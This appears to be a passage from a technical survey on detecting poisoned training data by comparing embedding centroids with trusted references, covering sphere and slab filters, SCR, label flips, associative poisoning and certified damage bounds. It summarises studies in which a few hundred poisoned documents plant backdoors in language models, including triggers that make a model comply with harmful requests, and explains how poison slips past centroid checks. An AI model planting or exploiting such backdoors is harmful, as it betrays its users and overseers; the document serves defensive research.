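The sphere rule discards an item that is too far from its class centroid in any direction. The slab rule discards an item only if it is too far from its class centroid along the line between the two centroids. Dividing the slab score by the distance between the centroids turns it into an ordinary distance.

In the toy dataset, the cat centroid is (1, 2) and the dog centroid is (5, 2). The next table gives scores for four images, all labelled "dog".

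| Embedding | Image | Sphere score | Slab score | Slab score as a distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | Ordinary dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | Cat with a false label | 4.1 | 16 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | Image halfway between the classes | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| (5, 5) | Odd image, no closer to the cats | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A sphere threshold of 2.5 flags the cat and the odd image but misses the one halfway between the classes, while a slab threshold of 6 flags the cat and the halfway image but misses the odd one. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) explains that the sphere rule treats all dimensions equally, while the slab rule considers only the line between the centroids. An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay just inside it under either rule.

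Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the defender knew the true centroids. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, instead computed them from a clean set that the attacker could not change. They tested both rules on four datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews, with a classifier that kept learning from a stream of items, 10% of them poisoned. The slab rule protected the classifier best, but errors were usually lowest with a threshold that kept only 70% or 90% of the clean items. Losing 10% to 30% of the data may be acceptable to someone who only wants a working classifier, but an investigator would have at least 10,000 flagged items to check in a dataset of 100,000.

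Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, counted how many poisoned images such a rule finds. In their first experiment, the attack altered images of one class so that a neural network's features for them resembled those of a chosen image from another class. A sphere rule that removed the 1% of images furthest from their class centroids found 395 of 800 poisoned images. A rule that compared each image's label with the labels of its 5,000 nearest neighbours found 799 but also removed 0.6% of the clean images. Against another attack, both rules found nearly all the poisoned images, but the sphere rule also removed 9.1% of the clean images and the neighbour rule 4.3%.

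These centroids came from the suspect data, and Peri and colleagues warn that poison can move the centroid when a class is small. A trusted centroid would avoid this problem, though it might not have found many more of the 800. The neighbour rule's success also depended on the attacks used. In *SAGE*'s tests on CIFAR-10, the same rule found on average between 19 and 219 of 500 poisoned images, depending on the attack and its strength.

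### Why direction matters more than distance

In a space with many dimensions, nearly all clean items are about the same distance from their centroid, and a moderate shift hardly changes that distance. In the earlier example of 100,000 items, a typical item was 0.84 from the centroid. Suppose the embeddings vary equally in 100 directions and poisoning shifts an item by 0.3 in one of them. By Pythagoras, its typical distance from the centroid grows only to 0.89. A threshold on this distance that flags 1% of clean items would catch about 8% of such poisoned items.

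If the defender knew the direction of the shift and measured only how far each item lies along it, a threshold with the same false positive rate would catch about 90% of the poisoned items. Clean items have a standard deviation of 0.08 in any single direction, so a shift of 0.3 stands out.

The slab rule has this advantage when poison moves items towards the other class, as false labels do. For other kinds of poison, the defender needs another way to find the direction in which the poison moves items. The defender could try the direction of the gap that raised the alarm, which runs from the trusted centroid to the new one.

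In the same example, 300 near-copies of an ordinary item moved the centroid by 0.0024, while chance typically added a gap of 0.0037 in a random direction. The observed gap therefore points only roughly towards the poison, with a cosine of about 0.54. The near-copies still stand out along this direction. They are 0.8 from the centroid, so they lie about 0.43 along it, roughly five standard deviations from the clean average. The sphere rule would miss all of them, because 0.8 is an ordinary distance from the centroid.

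This works less well for subtler poison. If the poisoned items are shifted by only 0.3, the centroid test reaches its threshold only when there are about 820 of them. They would then lie about 1.9 standard deviations along the observed direction. A cutoff that flags 1% of clean items would catch about a third of the poisoned items, along with nearly 1,000 clean ones.

Harmless changes can also dominate the direction. If the new dataset has a larger share of outdoor photographs than the reference, ordinary outdoor photographs will get the highest scores. Scoring each class separately reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

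### Comparing each item with every class

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) keeps the class centroid but describes each image more fully. Most methods take an embedding from one of a network's last layers. This method passes the image through a pretrained network and records statistics at every batch normalisation layer, which rescales features using their mean and variance. The means and variances from all these layers describe the image, and the same statistics over all images with one label describe the class.

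The distance between an image and a class is a weighted sum over the layers:

distance = sum of *g* × [*h* × cosine distance between means + (1 − *h*) × cosine distance between variances].

Here *g* is the weight of the layer and *h* sets the balance between means and variances. The method removes an image if its nearest class differs from its label.

With two classes and ordinary Euclidean distance, choosing the nearest centroid would amount to a slab rule that discards any item past the halfway point between the classes. De Gaspari and colleagues use a more complicated distance, but the reasoning is similar. The attacks they studied might alter training images of ships so that a network mistakes one particular frog for a ship. For this to work, the altered ships have to resemble frogs in the network's features, even though they still look like ships to a person.

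The tests used small datasets for adapting a pretrained network to a new task, with 50 images in each of ten classes, and counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence. Across three attacks and four types of network, filtering reduced the average success rate to 3.7% and kept accuracy within about 0.1 percentage points of that achieved by training on clean data. Most of the poisoned images that the filter missed had alterations that did not influence the network. With the nearest-neighbour rule instead, the three attacks still succeeded 8%, 66% and 48% of the time.

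The defender in this study had no trusted data, so the class centroids included the poison. The method's success is surprising, because poisoned images made up 14% of the dataset in these tests and were all labeled "ship". At least 70 poisoned ships would have outnumbered the 50 clean ones, so the ship centroid mostly reflected the poison. The method probably worked because the frog centroid was clean and the poisoned ships were even closer to it than to the ship centroid. Computing the centroids from trusted images would be safer.

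All of these tests used ships as the altered class and frogs as the target, and none involved a backdoor trigger. In a clean-label backdoor, this method would keep any image that carries the trigger but still resembles its own class more than any other.

### Rebuilding each item from clean examples

A class centroid is a poor baseline for an unusual but clean item. A photograph of a dog in snow may be far from the dog centroid and so look more suspicious than a poisoned photograph of a typical dog. *SCR* (Semantic Counterfactual Residualization; Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the class centroid with a separate baseline for each item. It needs a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples from every class.

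The features come from a classifier trained on the suspect data. For each item, SCR takes the clean examples of its labelled class, with features *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, and looks for the mix of them that best matches the item. The weights *w* cannot be negative and must add up to one. What remains is the residual:

residual = *x* − (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ).

Suppose four clean dogs are at (2, 0), (4, 0), (6, 0) and (8, 0), where the first coordinate reflects the background. Their mean is (5, 0). Another clean dog at (7.5, 0.1) is 2.5 from the mean, while a poisoned dog at (4.5, 1) is only 1.1 from it, so the sphere rule would rank the clean dog as more suspicious. SCR rebuilds the clean dog as a quarter of (6, 0) and three quarters of (8, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0.1). It rebuilds the poisoned dog as three quarters of (4, 0) and a quarter of (6, 0), which leaves (0, 1). This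 removes the background coordinate from both residuals, and the poisoned dog's is now ten times larger than the clean dog's.

Real features have too many dimensions for a few clean examples to reproduce an item this well, so clean items also have sizeable residuals. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many items in a class share. It fits a mixture model to the residuals to separate ordinary scatter from a group displaced in a common direction, and estimates the strength of the shift. If the shift is below a set limit, SCR removes nothing from the class. Otherwise, it scores each item by how closely its residual aligns with the shift. The scores of the clean examples determine the threshold for removing an item.

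### How well SCR works

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Some attacks used false labels and others used correct ones. With 30 clean examples per class, SCR found on average 99.7%, 99.9% and 99.8% of the poisoned images in the three datasets, with false positive rates of 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. It found at least 98% of the poisoned images in every test.

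None of the eight other detectors they tested was as reliable. The best average true positive rates among them were 86%, 69% and 87% on the three datasets, each from a different detector. The most relevant is SCAn, from *Demon in the Variant* (2019), which also uses clean data and models how features vary together as well as their class means. SCAn identified the poisoned class in 17 of the 30 combinations of attack and dataset. In those 17, it found at least 90% of the poison with almost no false positives. In the other 13 it found none, so its main weakness was identifying the poisoned class rather than the poisoned items within it.

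SCR removes images only from classes it flags, but its false positive rates are calculated over every clean image in the dataset, so they understate the share of clean images lost from the flagged classes. If SCR flagged only the attacked class, a rate of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 means it discarded about a fifth of that class's clean images. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 500 images per class, so under the same assumption, their much lower overall rates correspond to more than 40% of the attacked class. Even on CIFAR-10, when BadNets poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images, SCR flagged about 491 poisoned images and 505 clean ones.

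Discarding those clean images did little harm to a classifier retrained on the rest. The attacks' average success rate fell below 1% on every dataset, compared with 60% to 94% after removing the same number of images at random from each class. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a classifier trained on the original clean data. In the attacked class, accuracy was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned images. A developer who wants a safe model can use SCR's output without further sorting, but an investigator would still have to sort through it to find what the attacker had altered.

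### What the ablations say about centroids

Yang and colleagues tested which parts of SCR mattered by replacing or removing them one at a time. The table gives the average true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate, both in percent.

| Version of SCR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 / 1.96 | 99.9 / 0.43 | 99.8 / 0.23 |
| Class mean of the clean examples as baseline | 90.5 / 0.58 | 77.5 / 0.01 | 44.4 / 0.04 |
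| Mean of the five nearest clean examples as baseline | 80.1 / 0.37 | 88.4 / 0.01 | 65.6 / 0.04 |
| Single nearest clean example as baseline | 18.1 / 0.16 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Scoring by length of the residual, not direction | 70.2 / 0.72 | 16.0 / 0.02 | 25.5 / 0.03 |
| No class screening | 99.8 / 47.1 | 99.9 / 56.2 | 99.8 / 63.0 |

The second row is the most direct evidence of how much worse detection gets with a centroid as the baseline. With the class mean in place of the tailored mix, SCR missed about a tenth of the poison on CIFAR-10 and more than half on Tiny ImageNet. The row's averages are close to what SCR would score if it found all the poison in 11 of 12, 7 of 9 and 4 of 9 attacks and none in the rest. SCR probably still found nearly all the poison in some attacks but failed to flag the class at all in others.

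This version of SCR still looked for a shared shift, screened classes and scored items by direction, so its results are not those of a plain centroid comparison. The ablations did not test the sphere rule's combination of the class mean with scoring by length. That combination would probably do badly, since scoring by length was worse than using the class mean on all three datasets, even with the tailored mix. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which distance caught 8% of shifted items and direction caught 90%.

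The single nearest example is a worse baseline than the class mean, although it is closer to the item. A residual computed from one example contains the peculiarities of both images, which can obscure a shift that many items share. Averaging several examples reduces this noise, but the average may resemble a different kind of image. The tailored mix seems to work because it can average many examples while still matching the item.

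Removing the class screen left detection unchanged but made SCR discard about half of all clean images. A clean class has no shared shift, so the mixture model fits a direction to whatever pattern the items happen to have. The items then score higher along that direction than the clean examples that set the threshold, because the direction was fitted only to the items. Any defender who searches for suspicious items without first establishing that a class has changed risks the same mistake, since some direction will always make part of a dataset look unusual.

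With the screen in place, SCR flagged no classes in the original, unpoisoned versions of the three datasets. This is encouraging, but the datasets have only 310 classes in total. Even if the classes were independent, the result would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1% per class. At that rate, a dataset with 1,000 classes would have about ten false alarms, and each could remove many clean images from the class.

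### The price of a richer reference

Thirty clean examples per class comes to 300 images for CIFAR-10 (0.6% of the training data), 3,000 for CIFAR-100 (6%) and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet (6%). Yang and colleagues tried between 3 and 50 per class. Very small sets worked poorly because they covered too little of the variation within a class and gave an unreliable threshold. The true positive rate levelled off at around 30 per class, and more examples mainly reduced false positives. SCAn can use a smaller clean set for datasets with many classes. *Demon in the Variant* reports that a clean set of 1% of the training set was enough against attacks with up to eight triggers.

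Thirty trusted items are very few for a plain comparison of class centroids. With the embeddings from the earlier example, poison 0.8 away would have to make up about 12% of a large class before the gap reached the threshold. SCR's advantage is hard to judge because its tests also involved high poison rates within the attacked class. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 puts 500 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones in that class, or about 9% of the class. For some attacks on CIFAR-100, poisoned images outnumbered clean ones in the target class by five to one. None of the 30 combinations had a rate much below 9% in the attacked class, so the averages give little evidence about attacks that poison only 1% of it.

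SCR also assumes the attack has a single target class, though Yang and colleagues plan to extend the screening step to attacks with several targets. They obtained similar results with four network designs, all image classifiers. Documents for training a language model usually have no class labels, so a defender would have to group them, for example by topic or source, before SCR could choose which clean examples to mix.

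SCR may be more sensitive to a contaminated reference than a centroid is. A single poisoned example in the reference has little effect on a class mean, but SCR could give that example most of the weight when it rebuilds a poisoned item, leaving almost no residual.

Some other detectors tolerate a little contamination in the trusted set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested three versions of one such detector on CIFAR-10, with the attacker's trigger in 1% of the trusted images. For the best version, the probability that a random poisoned image scored higher than a random clean one fell only from 0.997 to 0.988. Contaminating the trusted set with images that had a different trigger made almost no difference.

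### Using the first confirmed cases

Someone who inspects the highest-scoring items may confirm that a few are poisoned. The methods above don't use these poisoned examples, but SAGE does. Its default reference for CIFAR-10 contained only 22 verified images, 20 clean and two poisoned.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found nearly all the poison from three attacks without triggers, but 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only about half of the 250 poisoned images, though this was enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Backdoors were also harder. Four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10 had success rates of 90% to 94% without SAGE and 13% to 46% with it.

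SAGE's false positives depended heavily on how the clean examples were chosen. SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images when its reference had equal numbers from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the clean examples were a random sample. With the random sample, it also needed about five verified poisoned images, instead of two, to find a similar amount of poison. A random sample of 20 images from ten classes will usually leave at least one class with no clean example, so a defender who can verify only 20 clean images should take two from each class.

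## Poison too small or too balanced to move the average

A defender who looks for poisoned items only after a shift in the centroid raises an alarm will miss any alteration that barely moves it. This can happen even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. The poison may be a tiny share of the data, its effects on the average may cancel out, or it may change only the labels or how features occur together.

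### 250 documents in a large dataset

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

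They trained 72 models, covering eight combinations of model size and amount of data, three numbers of poisoned documents (100, 250 and 500), and three random seeds. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. If perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

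The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest dataset held roughly 155 million documents, so 100 million is a realistic size for testing a centroid comparison. Suppose the reference and the new dataset each hold 100 million items, with the same covariance as in the earlier example of 100,000, and the 250 poisoned items are 0.8 from the ones they replace. The poison rate is 0.0000025, so the centroid moves by 0.000002, which is 4 trillionths when squared. The squared distance between clean samples of this size has a standard deviation of about 2 billionths, so the poison adds about 1/500 of a standard deviation.

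Reaching the usual threshold of three standard deviations would take about 9,600 poisoned documents, nearly 40 times as many as the 250 here. More unusual poison wouldn't be much easier to detect. Embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, and at that distance the 250 documents would still add only about 1/80 of a standard deviation.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is later training on much smaller datasets. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They varied the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula for the success rate. The next table compares the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success, according to the formula, with the number needed to reach the centroid threshold if the poison were 0.8 away and the reference were as large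 as the fine-tuning set.

| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned examples for 80% success | Poisoned examples to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 96 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 305 |

The attack becomes only slightly harder as the dataset grows, while the number of poisoned examples needed for detection rises with the square root of the dataset's size. The formula is only a rough fit, and Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results. But they observed much the same thing directly with GPT-3.5-turbo. A backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

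All of these backdoors produce simple behaviour, and more complex behaviour might need more data. Further training can also weaken them. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor worked less than 30% of the time. The same kind of training reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, a smaller open model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the full training that turns a language model into an assistant.

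A defender has better ways to look for so few documents than comparing global averages. A filter that scores each document separately might find the random tokens, because they are very unlikely text, but it would be less useful against the language-switching poison, which contained fluent German. Comparing one source at a time could also help. If all 250 pages came from one website with 10,000 pages in the dataset, they would be 2.5% of that site's pages, well above the 0.96% that a comparison with 10,000 trusted pages from the site can detect.

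### When the count matters and when the share does

Adding clean data to a dataset always dilutes the poison's effect on the centroid, but it may not dilute the effect on a trained model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines when clean data dilutes the effect on the model, using a regression model simple enough to solve exactly. Each training example carries information about only one of many directions, and each direction is like a separate fact to be learned.

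Suppose there are a million examples and 500,000 directions, an average of two examples per direction. A poisoned example then shares its direction with about two clean ones and can badly distort what the model learns about that direction. Doubling both the examples and the directions would not weaken this effect. If the million examples cover only 100 directions, each direction has about 10,000 examples, and a single poisoned one hardly matters. With that many examples per direction, the damage depends on the share that are poisoned.

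The learner in this theory also caps the influence of extreme examples. With a fixed cap, poison adds error in proportion to the poison rate when clean data is scarce in each direction, and in proportion to the square of the rate when clean data is ample. The squared shift of a centroid is always proportional to the square of the rate, so averaging embeddings resembles the case with ample data. If the learner instead uses the best cap for each poison rate, the result depends on how common extreme values are. In one such setting, simulations confirmed that cutting the poison rate to a hundredth cuts the added error to a tenth when clean data is scarce and to a hundredth when it is ample.

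A trigger that never occurs in clean text seems closer to the scarce case, because no clean examples train the model to respond to it differently. This could help explain why a fixed number of documents is enough. However, Halder and colleagues measured how much quality dropped on clean data, not how well backdoors worked, and their exact results apply only to the simplified model.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) defines a trigger's strength as how far it shifts an input, and compares the strength needed against two classifiers. The first is linear, and the trigger affects it only by shifting the mean of the poisoned group. The second adds a quadratic term and can learn to respond to the trigger itself. If the share of poison falls by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times stronger to keep the same success rate against the linear classifier,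 but only about 3.2 times stronger against the quadratic one.

The average input shifts in proportion to the share of poison times the strength of the trigger. In the same comparison, the shift therefore falls to a tenth for the linear classifier and to about a thirtieth for the classifier that learns features. A defender who uses attacks on linear models to judge how sensitive a centroid test is will expect larger shifts than an attack on a neural network needs.

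In simulated data with the same means and covariances as handwritten 3s and 8s, a trigger of strength 1 added to 1% of one class succeeded 97% of the time against the classifier with the quadratic term and 15% against the linear one. Seddik and Seddik offer their theory to explain the result of Souly and colleagues. It explains why a small share of poison can succeed, but not why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant as the dataset grows, because for a trigger of fixed strength, success in both of their classifiers still depends on the share of poison.

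### Changes that cancel

Even a large alteration can leave the average unchanged if it moves some embeddings one way and others the opposite way. In the toy dataset of two cats and two dogs, suppose someone replaces one cat and one dog:

| Image | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Second cat | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| First dog | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (0, 0) |
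| Second dog | (5, 3) | (7, 3) | (2, 0) |

The changes add up to zero, so the centroid stays at (3, 2), although half of the images are different. Other statistics do respond:

| Comparison of the two versions | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance between global centroids | 0 |
| Distance the cat centroid moves | 1 |
| Distance the dog centroid moves | 1 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 1.44 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, first coordinate | 0.25 |
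| MMD² with *s* = 4 | 0.159 |

The Fréchet distance is above zero because the variance in the first coordinate rises from 4 to 10. Four items are too few for a significant result, but any of the nonzero statistics could reveal the same pattern if it were repeated over thousands of items.

The class centroids move only because the two changes affect different classes. If someone instead moved the first cat from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and the second from (1, 3) to (3, 3), the cat centroid would also stay at (1, 2).

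Exact cancellation is unlikely by accident, but some natural alterations come close. Suppose someone swaps the names of two companies throughout a collection of news articles, so that each gets the other's reputation. If there are as many articles about one company as the other, and the swap moves the two groups' embeddings by opposite amounts, the average does not change.

Partial cancellation is much more common. If 300 edits each move an embedding by 0.8 in unrelated directions, they typically move the centroid only about a seventeenth as far as they would if they all moved in the same direction (the square root of 300 is about 17). The detection limits calculated earlier assumed that the poison moves embeddings in a common direction, so the test can be far less sensitive to varied edits of otherwise ordinary items.

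### Changed labels

Changing only labels never moves the global centroid, as the relabelled dog in the toy dataset showed. It can move the class centroids, by an amount that depends on the size of the class that receives the relabelled items.

Suppose classes A and B each have 5,000 items, and someone relabels 250 random items from A as B. Class B now has 5,250 items, so its centroid moves towards that of A by

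250/5,250 = 4.8% of the distance between the classes.

Class A has lost 250 items, but they were a random sample, so on average its centroid doesn't move. A defender who checks only class A may therefore find nothing.

The shift in B is easy to detect with a good reference. Suppose the class centroids are 0.8 apart, the variances within each class add up to 0.4, and the effective dimension is 100. With 5,000 trusted items from class B, the squared shift is about 66 standard deviations of the noise. Even 52 changed labels would reach the threshold of three. The shift would be smaller if the relabelled items already resembled class B, as accidentally mislabelled items often do. The centroid of A would then move slightly away from B, because A would have lost the items most like B.

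Counting the items in each class is an even simpler check, since A falls from 5,000 to 4,750. But if someone also relabelled 250 items from B as A, both counts would stay the same. Each class centroid would still move 5% of the way towards the other, so the centroids would reveal the change.

Class centroids work less well when a small class loses items to a very large one. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a neural network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the whole dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 truck recordings in the training set. The network then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, averaged over three training runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without poisoning.

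The size of this effect is uncertain. More than 130 trucks still had correct labels, and doubling the number of changed labels did not change the success rate. If the network had recognised most trucks before the attack, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Accuracy did not change, which suggests that the network was already poor at recognising trucks, or that its accuracy on other vehicles happened to improve. Dahme also lists a third setting with 192 changed labels, which is more than the number of trucks available.

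A centroid comparison has this problem whether or not these doubts are justified. If the training set had about 5,700 cars, adding 48 trucks would move the car centroid by only 0.8% of the distance between the two classes. Under the same assumptions as for classes A and B, and with an equally large reference, the squared shift would be about 2.3 standard deviations, just short of the threshold. The truck centroid would not move on average. But anyone who knew the original class counts would immediately notice that a quarter of the trucks were missing.

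Overall accuracy is a poor check for attacks on rare classes. As Dahme points out, an attack that affects only one class cannot lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data, which was less than 3% here. Measuring accuracy for each class would have revealed the problem, as long as the test labels were correct.

Hashes can catch any changed label, but only if they cover the labels. In this attack, a hash of each audio file would still have matched. Dahme hashes each recording's identifier, label, audio and computed features together, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and changing a single label changes the final hash. When Dahme's program received a dataset with poisoned labels, it detected the mismatch and stopped.

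### Changed associations

An attacker can also change how often two features occur together without changing how common either one is. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* describes this for two features that each item either has or lacks. The attacker adds equal shares of items with both features and items with neither, and removes the same share of items with only the first feature and of items with only the second.

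The largest alteration in the study used photographs of faces, and the two features were high cheekbones and being male. The next table shows each group's share of the dataset.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Male only | 0.29 | 0 |
| High cheekbones only | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Both features | 0.13 | 0.42 |

In both versions, 42% of the faces are male and 45% have high cheekbones. But the correlation between the two features rises from about −0.25 to about 0.94. This took 70,170 replacements, or 58% of the dataset.

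The study trained ten image generators on clean data and ten on poisoned data for each of six combinations of generator, dataset and pair of features. The poison changed the association between the two features in the generated images in the intended direction every time, though less than in the training data. For cheekbones and sex, the correlation in the images rose from −0.135 to 0.440 with one kind of generator and from −0.063 to 0.161 with another. A separate experiment on a different pair of features varied the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. The effect was statistically significant at 10% control but not at 5%.

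In the study's test of stealth, the frequencies of individual features in the generated images did not differ significantly between clean and poisoned generators in any of the six combinations. With only ten generators on each side, this doesn't rule out small differences. Poisoning significantly changed the Fréchet distance between the generated images and the training data in three of the six, raising it in two and lowering it in one. The study still describes the attack as stealthy because a real victim would probably have no clean generators for comparison.

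These measurements say little about a defender who compares training data with a trusted reference, since they concern generated images. Keeping the frequency of each feature constant also doesn't guarantee that the average embedding stays the same. Let *q* be the share added to each of the two growing groups, and let *m* with a subscript be the mean embedding of a group. Then

centroid shift = *q* × (*m*_both + *m*_neither − *m*_male only − *m*_cheekbones only).

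The expression in brackets is zero if each feature moves the embedding by the same amount whether or not the other is present, but real encoders don't have to work this way. With *q* = 0.29, two datasets of 100,000 images and the embeddings from the earlier example, the test would reach its threshold if the expression's length were only about 0.008. A centroid comparison could therefore quite possibly detect the study's largest alteration. If the attacker replaced only 2% of the images, *q* would be 0.01, and the length would have to be about 0.24.

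Class centroids can help if one of the features is also the label. If the dataset were labelled by sex, the share of male faces with high cheekbones would rise from 31% to 100%, which should clearly move the male centroid. Without labels, the defender can use the Fréchet distance or MMD, as in the earlier two-corner example, if the encoder represents both features.

A defender with labelled features can also count how many images contain each pair of features. Forty features form 780 pairs. With 120,000 images in each of the reference and new datasets, replacing 2% of the images would change the share with both features by about seven standard errors, enough to stand out even after a correction for 780 tests. However, according to the study, attackers can choose features that nobody has labelled.

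An attacker can change associations even more simply in an image–caption dataset, by shuffling the captions among the images. The images and captions themselves are unchanged, so if an encoder embeds them separately, the centroid of each set stays the same, as does any other statistic computed on only the images or only the captions. A defender would have to examine the pairs, for example by measuring the similarity between each image's embedding and its caption's.

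### What each check can see

The table below is for a defender who compares hashes with those of an exact clean copy and uses a large, independent clean sample for the other checks. The defender computes MMD on the input embeddings, without labels. Entries marked "D" are derived from the definitions and calculations above. The only entry measured in an experiment, marked "M", comes from Dahme's test of the Merkle tree.

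| Alteration | Global centroid | Class centroid | MMD | Exact hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 items replaced among 100 million | No (D) | Only if they are concentrated in a small class (D) | No, at ordinary bandwidths (D) | Yes (D) |
| Changes that cancel in the average | No (D) | Yes, unless they also cancel within each class (D) | Yes, with enough altered items (D) | Yes (D) |
| 250 of 5,000 items in class A relabelled as B | No (D) | Yes, in class B (D) | No (D) | Yes, if the hash covers labels (M) |
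| Association between two features changed | Only if their effects on the embedding don't simply add up (D) | Usually, if one of the features is the label (D) | Yes, if the encoder represents both and enough items change (D) | Yes (D) |

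## Attackers who know the test, and what can be guaranteed

The poison in the last section could pass a centroid comparison even if the attacker did not know about the test, but an attacker who knows about it can choose poison specifically to pass. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a defence works, following the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. The defender then needs to know how much harm poison can do after passing the test.

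### What a passed comparison rules out

If a dataset passes the comparison, there is a limit to how far poison can have moved its average. In the earlier example with 100,000 items in each dataset, the test catches a shift of 0.0034 about 95% of the time. An attacker who knows both clean samples exactly could get a larger shift past the test by making the poison offset the chance gap between their centroids. Even then, the shift cannot exceed the chance gap plus the threshold, typically about 0.0082 in total.

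This limits the shift but not the amount of poison. If the inserted items have the same mean as those they replace, an attacker could replace the whole dataset and still pass the test.

Whether a limit on the shift protects a model depends on how the model uses the data. A classifier that assigns each item to the nearest class centroid learns only the centroids, so if they all pass the comparison with the reference, poison can have changed the classifier very little. A neural network learns from much more than averages, so passing the comparison doesn't give it similar protection.

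If the defender checks each item and accepts only those within a distance *r* of the trusted centroid, an attacker who adds items at a poison rate *e* can move the centroid by at most about *e* × *r*. This filter also limits what any single item can contribute to training, so the defender can calculate a bound on the damage.

### A bound on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues, who defined the sphere and slab rules for discarding items, calculated how much harm poison can do if it passes both rules. They considered linear classifiers and an attacker who adds items to raise the overall error rate. They measured mistakes with the hinge loss, which is zero for an item well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as the item moves towards the wrong side. This loss is at least 1 for every misclassified item, so any upper limit on its average also applies to the error rate.

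With enough data, a classifier's average loss on new items is close to its average loss on the clean training items. Adding the losses on the poisoned items can only raise the total, because the hinge loss is never negative. Training finds the classifier with the lowest total, so that total is no higher than it would be for any other allowed classifier. The defender can therefore pick any fixed classifier and calculate

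worst-case loss ≲ average loss on clean items + *k* × greatest loss on any item that passes the filter,

where *k* is the number of poisoned items divided by the number of clean ones. Suppose a classifier has an average clean loss of 0.05, and no item that passes the filter can have a loss above 2. With three poisoned items per 100 clean ones, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11, so the error rate should stay below about 11%. Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the classifier that gives the lowest bound. Their argument also assumes that the filter doesn't remove clean items that matter for training.

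They applied both filters to two image datasets and a collection of film reviews. The next table gives the highest test error their attacks achieved.

| Data | Poisoned items per 100 clean | Source of the centroids | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30 | True centroids | At most 4% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30 | Poisoned data | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 30 | True centroids | At most 4% |
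| Dogs and fish | 30 | Poisoned data | 22% |
| Film reviews | 3 | True centroids | 23% |

Without poison, the error was about 1% on the image datasets and 12% on the reviews. With true centroids, the bound guaranteed that no attack could push the error above 7% on the first image dataset or 10% on the second.

The guarantee weakens when the centroids come from the suspect data, because the poison then changes the filter as well as the classifier. It can shift the centroids and turn the line between them, so that the slab rule accepts items it would otherwise reject. A bound must then cover every filter the poison could produce. With five poisoned items per 100 clean ones, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image datasets were safe, but with 30 per 100 the filter gave little protection.

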